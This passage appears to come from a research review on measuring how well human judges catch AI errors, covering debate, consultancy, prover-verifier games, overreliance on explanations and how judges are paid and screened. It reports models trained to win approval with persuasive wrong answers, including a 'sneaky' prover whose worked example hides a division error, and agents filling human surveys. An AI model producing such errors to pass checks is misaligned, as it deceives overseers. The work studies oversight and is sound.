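The story-only judge's sensitivity approaches λ = 2 at a rate of β = 1/60 per second after a 20-second start, so at three minutes this judge accepts 18% of ordinary wrong answers. The judge would accept 23% of persuasive wrong answers if they slowed the judge down, so that β was 1/120, or if they left β unchanged but lowered λ to 1.58. After ten minutes, the slowed judge accepts 16% of the persuasive answers, the same as for ordinary ones, while the judge with the lower λ still accepts 21%, and more time won't help. An overseer can therefore solve the problem by paying for more hours if persuasive answers only slow judges down, but needs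 a better method of checking if they lower λ.

### Faults in the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found two serious faults in the reading task. First, the reward model was not given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being true. Second, the model in training was given only the beginning of each story. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of these shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. Training could therefore hardly have taught the model to answer correctly, which left persuasion as the main thing it could learn.

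When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full stories, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and made some smaller changes, training on general preferences raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the original pattern depended on more than the missing text. In the programming task, they found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense programs. Wen and colleagues defended withholding the story as realistic, because people with little time can't check long articles either.

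This criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading. It does less to weaken the finding that judges accepted many more of the trained model's wrong answers, even with the passage in front of them. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human experiment. The false-accept rates remain evidence of what people do when they see persuasive errors, but they are little evidence of how often a well-trained model would produce them. The models also dated from 2023 and were small by current standards, with seven billion parameters each.

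### Solutions trained to be easy to check

Training can also make answers easier for people to judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to solve grade-school maths problems in a way that a much weaker model could check. They based the method on the prover and verifier of complexity theory. The prover, which solved the problems, came from the GPT-4 family. The verifier, which checked the solutions, was a smaller model pretrained with about a thousandth as much compute.

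In each round, the verifier first learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The prover then trained in two roles. It was rewarded for convincing the verifier with right solutions in the helpful role and with wrong solutions in the sneaky role. The next verifier trained on a mixture that included these new solutions, so verifiers saw increasingly deceptive errors as the rounds went on.

To test whether the solutions also became easier for people to check, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each one, without a calculator or scratch paper. Each contractor saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each stage of training, worked for at most four hours, and did not learn which verdicts were correct. The experiment produced 15,983 verdicts, or about 200 hours of judging at 45 seconds each. The researchers excluded four contractors who did no better than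 chance.

An OpenAI team asked contractors to judge solutions, including some from a prover trained only to get the right final answer. This prover solved the most problems, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. OpenAI reported that people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

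From round to round, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they could judge its solutions as well as they could judge the starting model's, and it solved many more problems than that model did. It still solved fewer than the prover trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

The sneaky role's wrong solutions became harder for people to detect. An early one explained a problem about selling lemonade by discussing the meaning of the word "lemonade". A later one calculated how much two flatmates should each pay for paint. It correctly added up 1,150 square feet, but when it divided this by the 400 that a gallon covers, it gave 3.25 instead of 2.875. It then had the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75. All the later steps followed correctly from the wrong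 division, so a hurried judge could easily miss the error.

The evidence on sneaky solutions is much weaker than that on helpful ones. It comes from an earlier pilot with ten contractors and a one-minute limit, in which everyone judged the rounds in the same order over a month. Their accuracy fell from round to round. Fatigue could explain some of the fall, though practice would have raised accuracy.

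In the main experiment, Kirchner and colleagues left out problems for which a prover's solutions were all correct or all incorrect. As a prover improves, the problems it still sometimes gets wrong are probably harder. If the remaining problems differed between provers, the comparison could exaggerate the harm from training only for correctness and hide some of the benefit from training for checkability. Comparing errors on the same problems, as Wen and colleagues did, would have avoided this.

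The benefit also depended on the verifier's size. The prover's solutions were hard to read when the verifier was as large as the prover or had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, and that a very small verifier can't check solutions at all. They did not fully tune these versions, so the range of verifier sizes that work may be wider than it seems.

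### Explanations that save time

The material shown with an answer can also change how well judges can check it in a given time. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 online workers decided whether factual claims were true. The claims came from a game in which people write statements to fool others, and half were false. Each worker checked 20 claims with one of five kinds of help and no time limit.

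With ten passages from Wikipedia, people took 2.53 minutes per claim and were right 73% of the time. With a short explanation by ChatGPT instead, they took 1.01 minutes and were right 74% of the time. The explanation saved about a minute and a half per claim without lowering overall accuracy. But ChatGPT's verdict was wrong for 22% of the claims, and accuracy looks very different when those claims are counted separately.

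| Help given | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% | 0.25 |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | 0.76 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 |

The last column is calculated from the published rates, counting disagreement with ChatGPT's verdict as rejecting an answer. People given only the explanation agreed with ChatGPT's verdict 65% of the time when it was wrong. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so their timings did not indicate which explanations were wrong.

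The overall figures depend on how often ChatGPT was wrong. With the rates in the table, people judge answers more accurately with explanations than with passages only if ChatGPT is right more than about 70% of the time. If ChatGPT were right half the time, accuracy would be 61% with explanations and 67% with passages. If it were right 95% of the time and people behaved the same way, accuracy would be 84% with explanations and 78% with passages, although people given explanations would still miss 65% of its errors.

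Si and colleagues tested two-sided arguments as a way to reduce overreliance. People who read them caught more of ChatGPT's errors but also rejected more of its correct verdicts. Their d′ was almost the same as with a one-sided explanation, which suggests that the two-sided arguments made people less willing to agree without making them better at telling right from wrong. With only 16 people in each group, modest differences in d′ could be due to chance.

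### Human studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments find a similar pattern. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates difficult science and maths problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Half the answers were wrong. Each group of 25 people saw either the answer alone or the answer with one of four kinds of explanation.

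The published figures imply that people who saw only the answer accepted 61% of right answers and 53% of wrong ones. With an argument that the answer was correct, they accepted 75% and 58%. With the model's full reasoning, they accepted 76% and 55%, and with arguments on both sides, 68% and 47%. Overall accuracy was 60.4% with either the full reasoning or the two-sided arguments, and d′ was about 0.58 and 0.54 respectively. These numbers don't support as sharp a distinction as Palod and colleagues draw when they conclude that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. As in the fact-checking study, two-sided arguments mainly made people more reluctant to accept answers.

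Recchia and colleagues found that arguments for both answers made people more accurate when the model's own guess was wrong, although they had not planned this analysis in advance. A model's arguments can sway people even on questions that require no special knowledge. For *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), researchers collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to commonsense questions were. The ratings shifted when people read a model's argument for or against an answer.

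People may also fail to notice that a source is always wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. When participants learned the correct answer after every conversation, a consistently right assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, with no reliable advantage for the consistently right assistant. An experiment that reveals the answer after each verdict may therefore understate how often judges would accept an unreliable system's errors in ordinary use, where nobody can tell them the answer.

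No published study appears to have repeated the human experiments of Wen and colleagues or Kirchner and colleagues with the strongest current models. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a way to keep solutions checkable without losing accuracy, in which one model solves the problem and another rewrites the solution for the verifier. It leaves tests with people to future work. Nobody has shown how much longer people need to catch a current model's most persuasive errors than those of a model from 2023.

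### Natural, planted and persuasive errors

A study of checking cost should include natural, planted and persuasive errors, and report a separate false-accept rate for each type at every time limit.

Natural errors are the mistakes a system makes in ordinary use. A random sample of its output gives the best estimate of what judges would miss today. But a good system makes few such errors, and the experimenter can count only those that the answer key identifies.

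The experimenter can plant an error by changing one step of a correct answer. The experimenter then knows exactly where the error is and can show the original answer to other judges as a matched comparison. But planted errors can be too obvious. The AI judges that Chen and colleagues tested caught more than 99% of them, which left almost no room to measure a difference between conditions.

Persuasive errors come from a model trained to win approval or instructed to mislead. Ideally, the training should target the judges' own shortcuts, as the reward for passing two simple tests did. Even then, the result shows only how judges cope with one attempt to fool them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* sets a higher standard by requiring a limit on false accepts that holds whatever the AI system does. For example, if a conference schedule breaks any of its 50 requirements, an organiser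 who checks one at random has at least a 2% chance of finding a conflict, however well the system argues that there is none. A sample of persuasive answers cannot guarantee such a limit, because another system might argue better.

Each source should supply both right and wrong answers, because otherwise judges may learn to recognise a source by its style. Kirchner and colleagues found that in the first round of training, a very small model could distinguish helpful solutions from sneaky ones almost perfectly, probably from superficial features. If all the persuasive answers in an experiment are wrong, a judge who notices their style can reject them without finding an error.

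A single combined rate would hide how much the value of extra time depends on the kind of error. In the earlier invented case, doubling the time lowered the false-accept rate for natural errors from 30% to 20%, and each extra error caught took ten hours. Suppose the rate for persuasive errors falls only from 60% to 55%. If all the errors were persuasive, each extra one caught would take 20 hours. In a test with equal numbers of both, the combined rate would fall from 45% to 37.5%, which understates the benefit of extra time for natural errors and overstates it for persuasive ones.

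Measuring a separate rate for each kind of error takes more verdicts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Wen and colleagues found on programs, an experimenter needs about 110 verdicts on each kind. Natural, planted and persuasive errors together need about 330, and an equal number of verdicts on right answers brings the total to about 660. At ten minutes per verdict, that is about 110 hours of judging for a single time limit.

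## Recruiting, paying and monitoring the judges

Judges who don't try distort the measurement of how well people can check answers, even over a hundred hours of judging. Suppose a fifth of the six-minute judges in the invented case accept or reject at random. The group's false-accept rate rises from 30% to 34%, its false-reject rate rises from 10% to 18%, and d′ falls from 1.81 to 1.33. An experimenter who didn't know this would conclude that the answers are harder to check than they are. The experimenter would also underestimate the benefit of extra time, because judges who answer at random do no better with 12 minutes than with six.

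Survey researchers call milder versions of this behaviour satisficing, which means stopping at an answer that seems good enough instead of doing the work the task requires. In 1991, Jon Krosnick divided that work into four steps: understanding the question, recalling relevant information, forming a judgment and reporting it. Some people do every step less carefully, and others skip recall and judgment. Krosnick expected more satisficing when a task is hard and when people have less ability or motivation.

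The shortcuts Krosnick described include agreeing with whatever a question asserts, saying "don't know" and picking an answer at random. In an oversight experiment, a judge who always agrees accepts every answer, right or wrong. A judge who says "don't know" lowers coverage, and one who picks at random accepts more wrong answers and rejects more right ones. Difficult questions also encourage shortcuts, so low effort and inability tend to occur on the same questions, and error rates alone can't separate them.

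### What each way of paying rewards

Imagine a judge who can check an answer properly in six minutes and is then right 80% of the time, on a test where half the answers are wrong. The judge can also guess in 30 seconds and be right half the time. If there is always another answer waiting, the judge's hourly earnings are:

| Payment | Guessing (120 verdicts an hour) | Checking (10 verdicts an hour) |
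|---|---|---|
| $1.50 per verdict | $180 | $15 |
| $15 per hour | $15 | $15 |
| $15 per hour, plus $1 per right verdict | $75 | $23 |
| $15 per hour, plus $1 per right verdict, minus $1 per wrong one | $15 | $21 |

Paying per verdict makes guessing 12 times as lucrative as checking. Hourly pay removes that incentive but gives judges no reason to check, and a judge who stretches a six-minute check to 12 minutes earns twice as much for it. That would inflate the checking cost the experimenter wants to measure. A bonus for right verdicts makes guessing attractive again, because a guess is right half the time and a wrong one carries no penalty. Checking pays better only when wrong verdicts reduce the judge's pay, or when the experimenter limits how many verdicts a judge can give. With a limit of ten verdicts an hour and no penalty, guessing would earn $20 and checking $23.

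Equal rewards and penalties can fail to give judges a financial reason to check answers when errors are rare. Suppose 10% of the answers are wrong, and judges gain $1 for a correct verdict and lose $1 for an incorrect one. A judge who accepts everything gains an average of 80 cents per verdict, while the six-minute judges, who are right 88% of the time, gain only 76 cents. If the penalty for accepting a wrong answer rises to $9, accepting everything gains nothing on average and the six-minute judges gain 52 cents.

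When an AI system has already recommended an answer, a judge who wants to save effort doesn't need to guess. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that deferring to the system can be rational even for a judge who would be more accurate alone. Let *g* be the reward for a right verdict, *l* the penalty for a wrong one, and *e* the cost of the effort of checking, in the same currency. The judge does best by accepting the recommendation unchecked whenever

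*P*(AI is right) ≥ *P*(judge would be right) − *e* ÷ (*g* + *l*)

Suppose the reward and the penalty are $1 each, and the judge would want $1.50 for the six minutes of work. The last term is then 0.75, so checking is worthwhile only if it makes the judge more than 75 percentage points more accurate than the AI. For a gain of 15 points to be worthwhile, the reward and penalty would have to total more than $10 per verdict.

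Holstein and colleagues tested two bonuses on 180 online workers, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, workers could accept an AI system's suggestion or work out the answer themselves. One group earned 6p for every right answer. The second earned 3p, plus 3p if they had chosen to work the answer out. The third earned 3p, plus 6p for working it out when the AI was not confident.

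People accepted the AI's suggestion without trying the task themselves 51% of the time with no bonus, 13% with a bonus on every photograph and 20% with the targeted bonus, but accuracy was similar across the three groups, at 64.3%, 63.2% and 65.3% respectively. Holstein and colleagues report these differences as statistically significant, though each is only about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people per group, differences that small could normally easily arise by chance, so the result probably depends on how the analysis weighted participants.

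Some people also collected the bonus without doing the work, by choosing to solve a photograph themselves and then entering the AI's suggestion. Several said so in their comments. The share of answers where a person chose to solve the photograph and gave the same answer as the AI was 17% with no bonus and 45% with the bonus on every photograph. Copying doesn't explain all of that increase, because people who solve more photographs themselves will also reach the same correct answer as the AI more often.

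Experiments on human decisions with AI help offer little guidance on how much to pay judges. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 such experiments with paid online workers. Fifty-two offered a bonus, but researchers rarely explained how they had chosen the amount, and only 12 papers discussed how pay might have affected the results. The few experiments that varied pay had mixed results. In one, rewards changed how much people over-relied on the AI, while in another the amount at stake did not affect how much people trusted it.

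Differences between tasks may explain some of this disagreement. Holstein and colleagues cite a finding by Ho and colleagues that paying for performance improves quality only on tasks where more effort produces better answers. On story questions, accuracy barely changed between time limits of 60 and 120 seconds, so a bonus might have little effect there even if people tried harder. If a bonus doesn't improve accuracy, the judges may already have been trying hard, or trying harder may not have helped.

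### Paying judges to admit uncertainty

In their two-turn study, Parrish and colleagues put more care into choosing and paying judges than most experimenters do. They advertised on the freelancing website Upwork and received 144 applications. Each applicant wrote a short paragraph on whether logic or evidence matters more in an argument, and a persuasive story about a favourite fruit. The team rated 56 applicants as strong and hired 32 of them, preferring people such as teachers, writers and lawyers. They then kept the 16 who did best in the pilot.

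These 16 judges compared pairs of answers to hard QuALITY questions, with up to five minutes per judgment. They could always open the story and see quotations chosen to support each answer. For some questions, they also read an argument for each answer. They judged once at that stage and again after seeing either counter-arguments or only the quotations that went with them. They answered on a seven-point slider that ran from full confidence in one answer to full confidence in the other, with abstention in the middle.

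Parrish and colleagues designed the bonuses so that judges would do best to abstain unless they were at least 60% sure. When judges turned out to be more confident than expected, they raised that threshold to 75%. The bonuses, in cents, were:

| Response | 60% scheme | 75% scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Right, fully confident | +60 | +45 |
| Right, moderately confident | +45 | +40 |
| Right, slightly confident | +30 | +35 |
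| Abstain | +15 | +20 |
| Wrong, slightly confident | −5 | −17 |
| Wrong, moderately confident | −30 | −33 |
| Wrong, fully confident | −60 | −55 |

The exact break-even points are slightly lower than intended. In the 60% scheme, a judge who is *p* sure expects 30*p* − 5(1 − *p*) cents from a slightly confident answer. This exceeds the 15 cents for abstaining once *p* is above 57%. In the 75% scheme, the break-even point is 71%.

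After the counter-argument stage, the results were:

| | 60% scheme, no arguments | 60% scheme, arguments | 75% scheme, no arguments | 75% scheme, arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 74.8% | 72.2% | 66.7% | 64.7% |
| Wrong | 17.5% | 20.7% | 13.7% | 13.3% |
| Abstained | 7.7% | 7.1% | 19.6% | 22.0% |
| Right, among those decided | 81.0% | 77.7% | 83.0% | 82.9% |

The new scheme significantly changed the judges' confidence ratings and roughly tripled abstentions. Neither the arguments nor the counter-arguments had a significant effect on accuracy. The study had so few judges that it could have missed a modest effect in either direction. Parrish and colleagues also selected only judges who were good at the task, and arguments might affect weaker judges differently.

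Many of the extra abstentions replaced right answers. Without arguments, abstentions rose by 11.9 points between the schemes, while right answers fell by 8.1 points and wrong answers by only 3.8. The judges were therefore only slightly better than chance at picking which answers to withhold. If someone else then has to judge the withheld cases, about two-thirds of that extra work is spent on cases the first judge would have got right.

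Money may not have caused the whole change. Parrish and colleagues changed the bonus scheme between rounds instead of assigning judges to schemes at random. They also told the judges that abstaining was a key part of the task and promised not to drop anyone for doing it often. Those messages may have mattered as much as the bonuses. Several judges had said in a survey that they avoided abstaining because they didn't want to appear indecisive or thought their job was to pick an answer.

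Paying judges to abstain can also weaken their incentive to work. Over 200 judgments in the 75% scheme, a judge who always abstained without reading anything would earn $40, while a judge who was right 75% of the time and always chose slight confidence would earn $44. In the 60% scheme, a judge with the same accuracy could earn $60 by always choosing full confidence and $30 by always abstaining. As the threshold approaches the accuracy a judge can reach, the judge's earnings depend more on knowing which answers are doubtful and less on getting more answers right.

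In the main experiment, Parrish and colleagues showed judges their bonus after each question to help them learn how confident to be. This probably improved the judges' calibration. To measure how judges perform without feedback, an experimenter can give feedback only during training, before the measured verdicts begin.

### A £6 bonus that made no difference

Recchia and colleagues tested a bonus directly in the first of their two studies. They recruited 192 people through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research, and paid each £18.16. Every participant answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. They first answered alone, then chatted with GPT-3.5 and answered again. Half also read the model's arguments for both options before the chat. The model's own answer was right for three of each person's four questions.

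Accuracy rose from 55% before the chat to 71% after it, but the model alone scored 75%. Participants who had read the two arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance.

In this experiment, a judge who simply copied the model's answers would have been right 75% of the time, more often than the average participant. A bonus for overall accuracy would therefore have rewarded deference, and overall accuracy is a poor guide to who was checking. The model's wrong answers are more informative. Each of the 192 participants saw one, and 72 ended up with the right answer anyway. In 20 of those cases, the model itself had argued for the right answer during the chat. In 40, participants had got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. So only about a fifth of participants caught the model's error by questioning it.

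Half the participants in Recchia and colleagues' study knew that they might earn a £6 bonus. Knowing this had no detectable effect on their accuracy or on how far they moved towards the model's answer. This is weak evidence about incentives in general, because the bonus did not depend on whether participants answered correctly. The researchers planned to show each person's conversations to an AI model and ask it to imitate the person's strategy on 72 other questions. The participant would earn the bonus if this raised the model's accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

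Participants could not know which behaviour would help an AI model a month or two later. Someone who thought they had a 5% chance of success would value the bonus at 30p, about one minute's pay at the study's rate. Nobody earned the bonus. The most successful participant's strategy brought the model to 84.9%, just short of the 85% required.

The comparison group also had an incentive. Recchia and colleagues promised those participants that, if their strategy passed the same test, they would be told and would join a pool of "super-contributors" for future studies. The bonus group was offered the same plus £6, so the experiment measured only the effect of adding a small and unlikely payment.

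Recchia and colleagues also excluded and replaced anyone who averaged less than two minutes per question, which removed the people a bonus might have affected most. Those who remained averaged about seven minutes per question, although they had been told in the instructions to expect some questions to take more than ten. They may have been satisficing, or they may have run out of useful things to ask.

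A better test would randomly assign judges to a flat fee or to a large bonus based on the accuracy of their own verdicts, with heavy weight on cases where the system is wrong. If the bonus group checks for longer and catches more errors, the flat-fee group was not doing its best. If the extra checking catches no more errors, effort was probably not the main obstacle.

### Research that strengthened belief in wrong answers

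For their second study, Recchia and colleagues wanted more committed judges, so they hired 106 freelancers in the UK who had already completed a small version of the task satisfactorily. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks and earned $17.50 per question. The subjects were the same as before, except that the medical topic was surgery. For each question, the judges stated how likely each option was, read an answer by GPT-4, and stated their probabilities again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes while recording their screens, and gave a final verdict. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half the judges also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

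The list did not help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Specialists who reviewed the lists for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

More worryingly for oversight, both groups in this study became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. If people weigh informative evidence well, research should on average make them less confident in wrong answers. Participants' explanations suggest why this didn't happen. One had found nothing that specifically disputed the AI's answer and concluded that it must be right. Another could not understand the legal material and sided with the AI because "more often than not, AI is correct". Recchia and colleagues attribute the pattern to confirmation bias,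 the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. However, only 12 answers were wrong, so a few questions with misleading search results could have strongly influenced this result.

Low effort is not a convincing explanation, since these people spent about 20 recorded minutes on each question. The questions were not impossible either, since a separate group of ten people researched them without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group's scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with four to six points among people who saw GPT-4's answers. The narrower spread would make sense if most people in the main study usually followed GPT-4, which would have pulled both strong and weak researchers towards its score of 75%. Ten people are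 too few to establish this, and Recchia and colleagues did not assign them to the group at random.

The last 39 participants could earn a further $15 for nearly every question they answered correctly. A participant who copied GPT-4's answers would collect an average of $11.25 per question, and research that raised accuracy from 75% to 80% would add only 75 cents. Few participants went beyond 20 minutes, although their instructions allowed it. Among people without the list, accuracy was 74% both with this bonus and without it. The instructions changed at the same time, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the bonus.

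### Removing careless judges without distorting the results

Experimenters often try to screen out inattentive judges, but every method of doing so also changes the pool in other ways. Parrish and colleagues' selection probably removed careless applicants, but it also removed careful people who were weaker at reading stories. A few of the 16 who passed may have been lucky in the pilot. Results from such judges apply to capable, conscientious overseers and probably understate how many errors an ordinary reviewer would accept.

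Dropping judges after the experiment for poor verdicts is riskier. Kirchner and colleagues excluded four contractors who did no better than chance. A judge may score at chance through carelessness, but also because the wrong answers were too persuasive to detect, which is what such an experiment is meant to measure.

Catch trials are questions with obvious answers that experimenters mix in with the real ones to check who is reading. They measure attention separately from ability, but a rule strict enough to exclude most random clickers can also exclude many careful judges. Suppose there are five catch trials with two options each, and a careful judge gets 5% of them wrong. If one mistake means exclusion, only 3% of random clickers pass, but 23% of careful judges fail. If the rule allows one mistake, 98% of careful judges pass, along with 19% of random clickers. Catch trials also miss judges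 who read every question but give up on the difficult ones.

A minimum time, such as Recchia and colleagues' two-minute average, catches judges who click straight through. It also raises the measured checking cost by removing the fastest verdicts, some of which come from judges who quickly spotted a real error. The rule can also bias comparisons between methods. Judges who have two arguments to read will pass a two-minute minimum more easily than judges who have none, so the rule excludes more of the careless judges in the group without arguments. To limit this problem, the experimenter can set the rule before collecting data, apply it to a practice task that is the same for everyone, and report the results with and without the excluded judges.

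Judges may check less carefully as they tire during a session. Recchia and colleagues spread 48 questions of 20 minutes each, 16 hours in total, over weeks and gave each participant a different random order. A random order keeps fatigue from always affecting the same questions, but it doesn't prevent fatigue or dropout. If the least motivated judges drop out, those who finish will look more diligent than the group the experimenter recruited.

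### Judges who hand the task to a chatbot

A paid judge can now avoid the work of checking by asking an AI system for the verdict. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) looked for AI use in a survey about drones that 250 Americans took in July and August 2025. They recorded keystrokes and flagged anyone who both copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted something into every open question, or who admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks. Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI, but a few misclassified people would not explain such a large gap.

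Suppose that a chatbot accepts 5% of wrong answers and the six-minute judges accept 30%. If 8% of judges secretly used the chatbot, the measured false-accept rate would be 28%. If 83.7% did, it would be 9%, and the experimenter would greatly overestimate how well people can check answers in six minutes. If the chatbot instead made the same mistakes as the system under test, it would approve that system's wrong answers, and the experimenter would underestimate how well people can check them.

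Common safeguards are not very effective. In Xu and Malkin's survey, flagged participants took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, so a minimum time would not have removed them. In Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues' *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers reported seeing AI-generated ones. Nearly two-thirds of those 44 had treated unusual speed as a sign of AI use. A simple comprehension question did somewhat better in Xu and Malkin's survey, but excluding everyone who failed it would still have kept 67% of the flagged participants and lost 9% of the others.

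Asking people not to use AI takes little effort and may help. On Prolific, the share flagged for AI use fell from 8% to zero when Xu and Malkin asked participants at the start to agree not to use it, although with 50 people in each group the drop could be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk had mixed results. Xu and Malkin estimate that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI, and 29.4% gave useless replies, such as answering "traffic jam" to a question about data policies.

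AI agents that operate a web browser can fill in a whole survey by themselves. When Xu and Malkin tested three of them in February 2026, Gemini refused every time. Claude completed the ordinary survey in 17 of 30 attempts. When the survey included a request for human answers only, Claude completed none of 30 and Perplexity's agent completed seven of 30. Agents that finished a survey nearly always disclosed that they were AI if asked. Newer agents, or agents instructed to lie by their users, may disclose this less often.

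Most of these signs depend on people pasting text into a survey, but a judge in an oversight experiment may only have to click "accept" or "reject". The judge could photograph the question, show it to a chatbot on a phone and click the button it recommends without leaving a trace. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning with each verdict gives the experimenter text to examine, but makes each verdict take longer. The screen recordings in Recchia and colleagues' second study would reveal a chatbot in another window, though not one on a phone. Supervising judges in person would also catch phone use, but would be more expensive. Judges who know they are being watched may also check more carefully than unobserved reviewers would, which would make human oversight look better than it is.

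## Comparing oversight methods at equal cost

What an experimenter holds equal can change which oversight method performs better. Suppose a debate leads to the right verdict 84% of the time and a judge working alone is right 70% of the time, but the debate takes up the time of three people. If five judges could each work alone within the same total hours, the fair comparison is between the debate and the majority verdict of those five. The main human experiments on debate and consultancy did not compare the methods in this way. Michael and colleagues matched only the length limits for each round, while Khan and colleagues matched the number of rounds and the word limit for the whole transcript.

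### What to count

The cost of a verdict includes the time the judge spends writing questions and waiting for replies. In one version of the experiment by Khan and colleagues, judges could question the AI debaters between rounds, and the models took 30 to 60 seconds to produce each new round. With three rounds, the two waits add one to two minutes to every verdict. These judges were not measurably more accurate than judges who read a finished debate.

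Human debaters have to read the source before they can argue about it, but they can use one reading for several debates. Michael and colleagues usually had two or three people read each story and then debate several questions about it in front of different judges. If a story takes 25 minutes to read, two debaters spend a total of 50 minutes reading it. Over three debates, that is about 17 minutes per debate.

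The time per verdict must also include a share of the time spent on training. The judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues spent more than a thousand hours on 6,476 verdicts, an average of at least 9.3 minutes each. Before the experiments, 30 recruits each judged 48 practice and screening questions. The 21 who passed then spent one to two hours on a game that teaches people to state well-calibrated probabilities. If each question took 9.3 minutes, this preparation took about 250 hours in total. That adds 16 minutes to each of the 953 verdicts in the final experiment, which is longer than the verdicts took. If the preparation time is also spread over the verdicts in the trial experiments, it falls to less than five minutes per verdict.

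Computing costs money rather than person-hours, so it needs to be counted separately. The debaters in the final experiment wrote at least 16 versions of each speech, and another model picked the most persuasive. A six-speech debate therefore required at least 96 drafts, while a consultancy required at least 48, each about twice as long.

### Fewer rounds, but not many fewer words

Michael and colleagues report that debates were 68% as long as consultancies and conclude that debate is more efficient. The 68% figure is based on the number of rounds, which averaged 2.7 for debates and 4.0 for consultancies. But the two debaters together wrote 1,319 characters per round, compared with 1,004 for a consultant. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 3,560 characters per debate and 4,020 per consultancy, which makes debates about 89% as long.

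| Measure | Human debate | Human consultancy | Debate ÷ consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 68% |
| Characters quoted from the story | 980 | 1,610 | 61% |
| All characters written by the experts | 3,560 | 4,020 | 89% |
| Person-minutes, three questions share the reading | 66 | 68 | 96% |
| Person-minutes, one question per story | 99 | 85 | 116% |

The last two rows are calculated from invented speeds: experts write 100 characters a minute and take 25 minutes to read a story, and the judge spends five minutes on each round. At these speeds, debate takes slightly less total time than consultancy when the experts read a story once for several questions. Consultancy takes less when they read it for only one question, because a debate needs two people who know the story. If only the judge's time counts, debate takes 13.5 minutes and consultancy 20.

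Michael and colleagues report rounds, characters and quotations but not hours worked, so their efficiency claim is based on length. Elapsed time would not help, because participants could take their turns whenever they liked. One judge apologised for overlooking part of an argument with the words "not sure where I was mentally last week". People who return to a debate after several days probably have to reread it, which they would not need to do in a single sitting.

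Answering these questions by reading the story would take even less time. People who had read the whole text answered 89% of the hard QuALITY questions correctly, so one reader with 25 minutes would probably do better than a debate that takes three people more than an hour. But the human debaters stand in for AI systems whose knowledge the judge can't acquire by reading, so the judge's time matters most.

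### Why a coin flip beat most judges

Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the formula

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who is certain and right at once scores 0, the maximum. A judge who says "50%" at the start and stops scores log₂(0.5) = −1. This is the coin flip that the judges had to beat.

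| | Human debate | AI debate | AI consultancy | Human consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 87 | 76 | 96 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 78% | 80% | 74% |
| Rounds | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Bits gained per round | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Average score | −0.89 | −1.20 | −1.16 | −1.24 |

The average judge scored better than a coin flip only in human debate, even though judges were right at least 74% of the time in every condition. The penalty for continuing, which took off about 0.2 points over four rounds, explains part of this, and overconfidence explains most of the rest. A judge scores −0.07 for giving the right answer a probability of 95% and −4.32 for giving it 5%, so a judge who always claims to be 95% sure must be right more than 78% of the time to score better than a coin flip, even with no penalty. Judges in human consultancy were right 74% of the time, and their stated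 confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points, compared with 11 in human debate.

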